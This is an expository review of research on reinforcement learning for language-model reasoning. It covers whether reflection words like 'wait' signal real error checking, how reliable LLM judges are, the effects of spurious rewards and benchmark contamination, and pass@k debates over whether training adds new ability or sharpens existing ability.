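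Before reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the partial solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. At the end of zero-RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Both rose, so the model might simply have become readier to write the word. Signal detection theory separates readiness from sensitivity with the measure

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

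where $z$ converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion below it. If the word appears equally often with and without an error, $d'$ is zero. The calculation gives

$$\text{before: } -0.073 - (-0.845) \approx 0.77$$

$$\text{after: } 0.634 - (-0.662) \approx 1.30$$

Kou and colleagues report 1.29 for the second value after a small statistical correction. If the model had become as ready to write "wait" as it did, but no more sensitive to errors, the hit rate would have been about 64% and the false-alarm rate about 34%. The actual hit rate was higher and the false-alarm rate lower, so in this run "wait" became better at separating errors from correct steps. This result refuted Kou and colleagues' prediction that the word would lose its connection to errors.

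A "wait" in a trace remains weak evidence of an error. If one step in ten is wrong, a "wait" follows a real error about 21% of the time with the base model and about 24% with the trained one. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and it records whether the model reacts to them, not whether it corrects them. In two Olmo 3 models that went through supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning changed sensitivity much less, raising it slightly in one and lowering it slightly in the other.

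Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps to test whether the word itself triggers a revision. The language model they used as a judge detected revisions more often after "Wait," than after "Next,". But it detected only 27% of the revisions that human annotators had identified, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the word itself has this effect.

### When a model does the counting

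Many studies of reflection rely on judges of this kind. In another check, ten annotators with PhD-level training agreed on labels for 60 sentences that Olmo 3 wrote before zero-RL and late in it. Kou and colleagues weighted the results to estimate how many sentences revised something earlier in the solution.

| Who labelled the sentences | Before zero-RL | Late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
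| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge model got the direction of change wrong because it was fairly accurate on the trained model's text but greatly overcounted revisions in the base model's text. This happened despite moderate overall agreement with the panel (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample was only 60 sentences, and the interval around the panel's 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Even so, anyone who uses a judge to compare a model before and after training should first validate the judge on both versions.

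### Training a model to solve and training it to verify

Verification can also be measured directly by showing a model a solution and asking whether it is correct. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used this test to see whether training a model to solve problems also makes it better at checking solutions. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics for 1,000 steps of GRPO each. The models were already instruction-tuned, so this is not zero-RL.

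One copy of each model received the usual reward for solving problems. The second copy also wrote solutions but received no reward for them. A program checked the solutions against the answer key, and the researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. The second copy then judged these solutions and received a reward when its verdict matched the program's.

The table shows each copy's accuracy in judging solutions written by a separate model, and the copy's own average accuracy and response length on six mathematics benchmarks.

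| Model | Trained to | Judging, before → after | Solving | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solve | 45.6% → 46.0% | 20.2% | 1,604 |
| 1.5B | Verify | 45.6% → 62.3% | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3B | Solve | 59.8% → 55.2% | 28.5% | 3,273 |
| 3B | Verify | 59.8% → 65.7% | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7B | Solve | 64.5% → 68.8% | 38.9% | 4,458 |
| 7B | Verify | 64.5% → 69.5% | 38.4% | 1,152 |

Training models to verify answers improved their judging at every model size, while training them to solve problems had no consistent effect on it. The models trained to verify also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with much shorter responses. Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to the models checking their work only when a check is worthwhile.

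The models' scores before training make the result less impressive at the largest size. Kou and colleagues measured the untrained 7B model at 74.8% on MATH-500. After training, Chen and colleagues' verifier scored 74.7% on the same benchmark and their solver 70.9%. The two teams used different settings, but it may be that neither kind of training improved the 7B model on this benchmark. The gain looks real for the 1.5B model, which scored 42.0% before training in Kou and colleagues' measurements and 54.6% as a verifier. Better checking could explain this gain, but so could practice at solving during verification training, since a model can judge a solution by working the problem again.

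*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) examines models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following or tool use. Each model judged its own solutions, either from the final answer alone or from the full trace. The trained models that were better at solving problems tended to be better at judging their solutions from the final answer alone (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging them from the full trace (−0.53).

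Both correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A model that approves everything it writes will score as well at judging as at solving, so the first correlation could appear without any improvement in checking. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by having every model judge the same solutions. The negative correlation depends heavily on one model, trained on all five domains together, whose average score on full traces fell from 83.3 to 58.1. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of roughly −0.35 across eight models. Training on tool use instead raised the score to 91.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model which must react to the results of its own tool calls learns to monitor what it is doing.

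### Whether reflection changes the answer

Even a model that checks its work well may gain little from doing so. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the gain in eight reasoning models, using 3,427 solutions from each to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. They used another language model to find each point in a reasoning trace where a candidate answer appeared, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the candidates they checked. Kang and colleagues defined reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

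More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues call a reflection confirmatory if the answer stays right or if the same wrong answer returns. The label therefore covers both the result a good check should give and a failure to catch an error. Their definition also leaves out every check before the first candidate answer. If a model notices and fixes a sign error halfway through a derivation, the benefit counts towards its first try in this analysis. The small gain is therefore a fair measure of rechecking finished answers, but probably underestimates what checking contributes as a whole.

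Reflection may be more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues took long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B and cut them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, to make six training sets. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on 28 million tokens from each set. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B's solutions, models trained on the longest version scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, even though they saw only half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues think extra reflections help by showing several ways to solve the same problem.

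The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models (2026), by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, looks for points in a trace where the model abandons one strategy for another. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and used GPT-4o to label over a million traces from checkpoints during training. Only 6.3% of the traces contained such a shift. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.6% of traces with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4% of those without.

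That comparison pools three kinds of task and exaggerates the harm. About 83% of the shifts came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy. On mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduces the gap to about 8 points, some of which may exist because models change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. On crossword clues, the difference was not statistically significant.

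The shifts did not become more helpful during training, but this model learned little from it, gaining only 4 points of accuracy on mathematics over 950 steps. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, but they give its rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another, so their figures for that model are hard to use.

### Forcing and suppressing the word

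Researchers can also intervene, either by making a model reconsider or by preventing it from writing the words. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let a model answer, then prompted it again with a cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. A second pass can therefore help, but the gain may not come from the word or the act of checking, because the model also got another attempt and more computation. A second pass with a neutral cue would help separate these explanations.

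When Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base write "Wait" in the middle of a solution whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens, accuracy on AIME problems fell from 10.0% to 6.3%. All 282 responses with six or more forced insertions were wrong. Yet the version trained by reinforcement learning wrote the word almost as often and was correct about twice as often as the base model. Accuracy evidently depends on where the word appears and what the model does next.

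To suppress a word like "wait", researchers set its score to minus infinity, so that the model can never write it. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), Wang and colleagues banned a list of such words. Kou and colleagues report that this reduced accuracy only slightly in models trained by reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues that it shortened those models' responses. Qian and colleagues (2025), however, found that suppressing thinking tokens reduced accuracy.

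Kou and colleagues conclude that deleting a marker is not enough to show what the marker does. They cite Yu and colleagues (2026), who found that suppressing such markers did not necessarily remove reflection. A model that cannot write "wait" can still write "however" or recalculate the result. If its accuracy holds up without the word, that accuracy may still depend on the checks.

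## What the base model already brings to reinforcement learning

In zero-RL, the model learns only from solutions it writes itself, so its initial habits determine what the reward can act on. The most direct way to test whether these habits also determine how much training improves the model is to keep the reinforcement learning the same and change the starting model.

### Latent behaviours

A behaviour is latent in a base model if the model already produces it at some measurable rate or under a suitable prompt. Reflection was latent in DeepSeek-V3-Base, which occasionally produced it. Saying that a network can represent a behaviour is a much weaker claim, because it means only that some setting of the network's weights would produce it. A freshly initialised network writes gibberish, but it can represent everything the finished model does, because the two differ only in their weights.

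Latency matters because of what reinforcement learning trains on. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use a method called MaxRL that makes this explicit. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that a sampled solution is correct. The update follows

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{+}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

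where $\pi^{+}$ is the model's own distribution over correct solutions. The right-hand side is the update that supervised fine-tuning would make if its examples were the model's own successes. By Bayes' rule, the share of those successes that contain a behaviour $b$ is

$$P(b \mid \text{correct}) = P(b)\,\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid b)}{P(\text{correct})}$$

Suppose a model checks its work in 2% of its solutions, and 30% of those are correct, compared with 10% of all solutions. Checking then appears in 6% of the correct solutions, so training pushes its rate from 2% towards 6%, and higher in later rounds. If the model never checks its work, training has no checking to reinforce, however useful it would be. In real training this limit is less strict, because an update on one solution also changes the probabilities of others that the model hasn't written.

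### The Countdown experiment

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play a number game called Countdown. The player gets a few numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. In one of their examples, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A model might solve it like this:

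1. Add the two large numbers and take away the product of the small ones: 25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 43.
2. Compare the result with the target: 43 is too high.
3. Give up on adding the large numbers and subtract them instead: 30 − 25 = 5.
4. Work back from the target: 32 is 8 × 4, so 5 and 3 have to make 8.
5. Check: 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32.

Steps 2 and 5 are verification, and step 3 is backtracking. Step 4 combines backward chaining (reasoning from the goal to what it requires) with setting a subgoal. A model that did none of these would probably stop at 43. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count these four behaviours in the models' solutions.

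Both models started with low scores and got the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished with a score of about 60%, and Llama with about 30%. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already produced all four behaviours much more often than Llama, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times Qwen's size. Size alone therefore doesn't explain how often a model produces them.

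Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues then changed the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using specified behaviours, and fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Llama primed with all four behaviours then matched Qwen. During reinforcement learning, Llama backtracked and verified more often, but used the other two behaviours less.

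Priming also lengthens a model's responses, and the added length alone might have helped. In tests of this possibility, Llama finished at only 30% to 35%, whether it was primed with empty reasoning traces or with traces of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones.

They then primed Llama with solutions that showed the four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as when primed with correct solutions, so the priming examples didn't need correct answers. But a failed search still contains correct arithmetic, comparisons with the target and sensible changes of direction, so this result doesn't show that any text with the right phrases would work.

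None of these controls contains competent reasoning without the four behaviours, but a further experiment comes closer to providing one. Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions with worked thinking, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on pages with the behaviours performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little. The two groups of pages may have differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that the behaviours themselves caused the larger improvement.

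Gandhi and colleagues say the behaviours are necessary for this kind of improvement, a claim that is harder to establish. Judging from their settings, each run sampled about 256,000 solutions, roughly a twentieth of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A behaviour too rare to matter in such a short run might become common in a longer one. They also tested only 3-billion-parameter models, and only on one game.

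This result is consistent with the zero-RL runs in which models improved greatly without writing "wait", because a model can check its attempts without commenting on them. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked.

### Reflection during pretraining

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) studied when a model first becomes able to correct errors. The researchers used 40 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from the training of three models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. All three were OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. The researchers had a stronger model plant small errors in correct worked solutions, so that each led to a wrong answer. They then added "Wait," to the end and let each checkpoint continue.

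In 231 of the 240 combinations of six task sets and 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint reached the right answer at least once. This standard is easy to meet, because one set has 9,070 problems and Essential AI counts every right answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error.

On a cleaned-up set of grade-school word problems, the rate at which models explicitly pointed out an error rose with the logarithm of pretraining computation (a correlation of 0.85). The rate at which they reached the right answer without mentioning the error showed almost no correlation (−0.01). As early as 198 billion tokens, about 5% of the way through its pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and corrected a count.

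The word "Wait," was part of the prompt, so the researchers tested what it contributed. They also ran the problems with no added word, and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," alone fitted a simple mixture:

$$a_{\text{wait}} = e\,a_{\text{mistake}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{none}}$$

Here $e$ is how often the model explicitly reflects after "Wait,", $a_{\text{mistake}}$ is its accuracy when the prompt includes an admission of a mistake, and $a_{\text{none}}$ is its accuracy without any added word. When "Wait," leads the model to acknowledge an error, it does about as well as when the prompt includes that admission; otherwise the word makes no difference to its accuracy. More pretraining raises $e$.

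The models had more trouble correcting their own errors. When the checkpoints' own failed attempts replaced the planted solutions, only 154 of the 240 combinations had a success. On the same word problems, explicit reflection, where a model writes that it has gone wrong, still rose with pretraining (0.75), but accuracy rose much less (0.32). This test is very demanding, though, because it includes only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had failed.

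Models therefore have a latent ability to reflect on someone else's errors well before pretraining ends. These experiments involve no reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether this ability makes later training more effective.

### Equal scores, different results

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to pretraining checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using synthetic arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers barely helped the early checkpoints but began to work on later ones.

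Two of the checkpoints had the same accuracy, 3.5%, before reinforcement learning. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Comparing best runs may exaggerate the typical difference, but the gap is large, and the starting scores did not predict it. The checkpoints differed in what Mao and colleagues call reachability, the highest expected score that a given kind of training can produce from a checkpoint within a fixed budget. Reachability can only be measured by training, whereas a latent behaviour shows up in samples from the base model.

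Mid-training can also change what the base model brings to reinforcement learning in other model families. In *OctoThinker* (2025), Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama models on high-quality mathematical text. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this substantially improved the models both before and after reinforcement learning. Together with the Countdown result, this suggests that Llama's weak response to reinforcement learning came from its training data, not its architecture.

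Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, which let them control its whole training history. They trained it on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text and 510 million tokens of worked logic puzzles, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles that combined the same reasoning operations in new ways. For some versions, they put the worked puzzles in a separate mid-training stage. For others, they mixed them into the last part of pretraining and, in most cases, into the reinforcement learning as well.

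Before reinforcement learning, the best version with a separate stage was more accurate than any of the mixed ones. Afterwards, the best mixed versions were more accurate, including on puzzles larger than any in training. As with the two OLMo 2 checkpoints, the score before reinforcement learning poorly predicted the score after it.

Final accuracy generally rose with the amount of worked puzzles mixed into pretraining, but the mixed versions could also revisit those puzzles during reinforcement learning, which may also have contributed. The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, which used a 760-million-parameter model and ordinary mid-training data. Mixing such data into reinforcement learning on mathematics left the model's accuracy in that subject about the same and mainly helped it keep its other abilities.

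### Random and wrong rewards

Another way to isolate the base model's contribution is to take the information out of the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty rewards, give a formula for how much a reward can teach. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^{+}$ and rejects right ones at rate $\rho^{-}$, the learning signal scales with

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

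A perfect checker has $J = 1$. A checker that decides by coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so $J = 0$ and the model should have nothing to learn from its verdicts.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found large gains even when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on spurious rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

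| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards. The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only when correct answers earned the reward.

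Shao and colleagues found a habit that could explain the difference, which they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program, which it could not run, and then predicted the output. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

They then made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without changing any weights. The table shows how often each model wrote code by itself, and its MATH-500 accuracy with and without the forced opening.

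| Model | Wrote code unprompted | Normal accuracy | With the Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Never | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Never | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B after SFT | 98.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, compared with 21.4 from training on random rewards. Code reasoning was thus a latent behaviour in the full sense, and making it more frequent could account for much of the gain from random rewards. Writing code hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and nearly all of that model's improvement came from questions on which it stopped writing code.

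Much of the gain may be recovery from a badly suited prompt, as with the smaller Qwen model that Liu and colleagues tested. Wu and colleagues found that most of the gain disappears when the baseline is the base model's score without the standard chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the base model with a few examples in its prompt.

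### How noise could strengthen a habit

If rewards are random, upward and downward updates to any token's probability should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping rule upsets this balance. With a common setting, the rule blocks upward updates once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and downward updates once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two tokens. A token with an old probability of 50% can leave the range in either direction, so it is pulled back from both sides. A token at 85% can leave only at the bottom, because leaving at the top would require a probability of 102%. The remaining updates then raise it again, so on average, noise strengthens choices that the model already strongly prefers.

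When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably helped, although individual runs still improved or got worse by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, it argues that stronger models write fewer wrong solutions for a random reward to reinforce, so the noise harms them less.

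Mao and colleagues tested whether that is enough by training two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, on identical stored solutions with identical random rewards. When the mid-training checkpoint had written the solutions, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9. Both received accidental rewards for the same number of wrong solutions, so something else about the models must have mattered.

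On solutions written by the earlier checkpoint, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points, but this comparison is much weaker because a single run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. Random rewards seem to have little effect in most runs and a large effect in a few. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw so little effect on OLMo 2.

### Whether Qwen had seen the test

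Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the Qwen results, which is that the model had seen the benchmark during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and had them continue. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
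| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of the problem text. This is hard to explain unless test problems were in its training data, which is known as contamination. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, training with weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, or at most about one and a half problems out of 30.

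To rule out memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily raised the model's score above the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at 5 steps that largely disappeared at 10, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that random rewards had merely helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

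The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Random rewards can help only if the model already has a useful habit that it underuses, and it may have none for long decimal arithmetic. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling memorised answers. But the model stopped writing code when they told the same problem through a different story. It may have memorised types of problem along with a method for solving them, in which case the explanations based on habit and contamination partly overlap.

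### The dispute in 2026

Several papers from 2026 favour contamination as the explanation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, says contamination largely explains the difference between Qwen and other families. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers through which random rewards bring out memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

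The strongest evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation comes from Mao and colleagues. Their OLMo 2 checkpoints improved on synthetic problems, which the models couldn't have memorised. In one experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the prompt layout and the instruction to solve a maths problem. With random rewards, a mid-training checkpoint's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from the random tokens, so training must have brought out something that the instruction alone was enough to trigger.

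It is therefore well established that Qwen2.5 was contaminated with MATH-500, but not how much of the 21.4-point gain this explains. Researchers also have not agreed on why noise strengthens a habit. The effect is unreliable even in Qwen. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing once the rewards for half of the questions were reversed. Researchers agree more on what the gains mean. In 2025, Shao and colleagues wrote that the rewards must be bringing out reasoning learned in pretraining. Their revised abstract of February 2026 says that gains from random rewards can fail to "reflect genuine capability improvements", and they now recommend using random rewards as a control in other experiments.

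Correct rewards may do more than bring out old habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code kept rising with random rewards, but with correct rewards it rose quickly and then fell as the model became more accurate at solving problems in ordinary language. On Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems, only correct rewards took the model beyond its best attempts before training.

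## Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions or makes old ones likelier

The untrained model had 16 attempts at each of those arithmetic problems. With 1,000 attempts, it might have solved as many as the trained model. Researchers have therefore tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability by letting starting models try each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 90% is sharpening, because the model could already solve it. If the model had failed all 10,000 attempts before training, reaching 90% would look like discovery.

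### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Averaging this over all the problems in a test gives pass@k. Nobody knows $p$, so researchers sample $n$ solutions and count the $c$ correct ones. Using $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives estimates of pass@k that are too low on average. Suppose $p$ is 50%, so that pass@2 is 75%. Two samples contain no correct solutions 25% of the time, one correct solution 50% of the time, and two correct solutions 25% of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, for an average of 62.5%.

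Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a standard estimator without this bias:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions, drawn from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. With 2 correct solutions among 10, the estimate for $k=3$ is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. When $k$ equals $n$, one correct solution raises a problem's estimate to 100%, so a single lucky answer has the most effect at the largest $k$.

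Pass@k can rank two models differently at different values of $k$. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model might solve one of them 90% of the time and never solve the other.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 16 | 15% | 50% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 50% |

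Training made this model 45 times better at one attempt and nearly halved its score at 256.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues published their comparison in April 2025 and revised it that November. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with zero-RL versions that other teams had released. They tested the models on six benchmarks, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem. With one attempt, the trained models solved more problems, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. The curves were similar for programming and visual reasoning, although the starting models in those tests had already had some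 fine-tuning.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
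| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large $k$, which is too strong a claim for these figures. After 150 steps the two were nearly level, and three of the five other algorithms they tried ended slightly above the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts. The evidence is clearer that further training kept raising pass@1 while pass@256 fell.

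The model trained with reinforcement learning solved almost no problems that the base model didn't. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't and missed four that the base model solved.

Yue and colleagues then measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of a text's token probabilities. A perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a typical token probability of 80%. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about as low a perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most typical solutions. They conclude that the base model's distribution already contained these solutions. But two problems are a small sample, and an average can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. If the base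 model would choose one crucial token only once in 10,000 times, that token raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

By contrast, distillation, in this case fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, raised the model's score at every $k$ they tested. This is to be expected, since the teacher supplies solutions that the student doesn't have to find. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *The Invisible Leash* by training the same base model on one dataset in two ways. Within 256 attempts, the model solved at least as many problems as before on all six benchmarks after SFT, but fewer on four of them after reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

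### The argument from pass@k

The case against discovery has this form:

1. Pass@k at large $k$ measures which problems a model can solve.
2. At large $k$, starting models match or beat the models trained from them.
3. So reinforcement learning adds no ability.

The conclusion follows only if ability means solving a problem at least once in several hundred attempts. That definition is reasonable for a programmer whose tests can identify the one working program. Someone who asks a question and reads a single answer has no way to pick out the correct attempt, so for that person the rise from 10.2% to 28.3% on Omni-MATH is a real gain in what the model can do. The argument therefore applies only to which problems the model can solve given many attempts, and even that narrower claim requires checking both premises.

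### Guesses and faulty reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one with probability

$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx 64\%$$

That would be about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as Yue and colleagues' trained model solved. Models don't guess uniformly, so the figure shows only that a correct AIME answer proves little at this $k$.

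To test whether lucky guesses explained the result, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any working. This left 18 of the 30, and the curves still crossed. They then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems it solved less than 5% of the time, and the trained model had one for four of six. This sample is small and includes only problems that survived the filter. Base models also caught up on other benchmarks, which is better evidence against lucky guessing. Yue and colleagues point out in a conference talk on the paper that answers on those benchmarks are much harder to guess. A program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck, and many Minerva answers are complicated expressions.

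Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a different measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its zero-RL version, and had an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and on AMC23, an easier contest, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that MATH-500 and AMC23 were too easy or already familiar, and that training on problems with whole-number answers transferred poorly to Minerva.

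They also prove a theorem about why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$, and a share $q$ of the sampled solutions are sound. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

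where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $q=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, sound solutions get +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning although the checker never looks at it. But the theorem needs some sound solutions in the group. If $q$ is zero, there are none to reinforce, so this is a result about sharpening, and it leaves discovery open.

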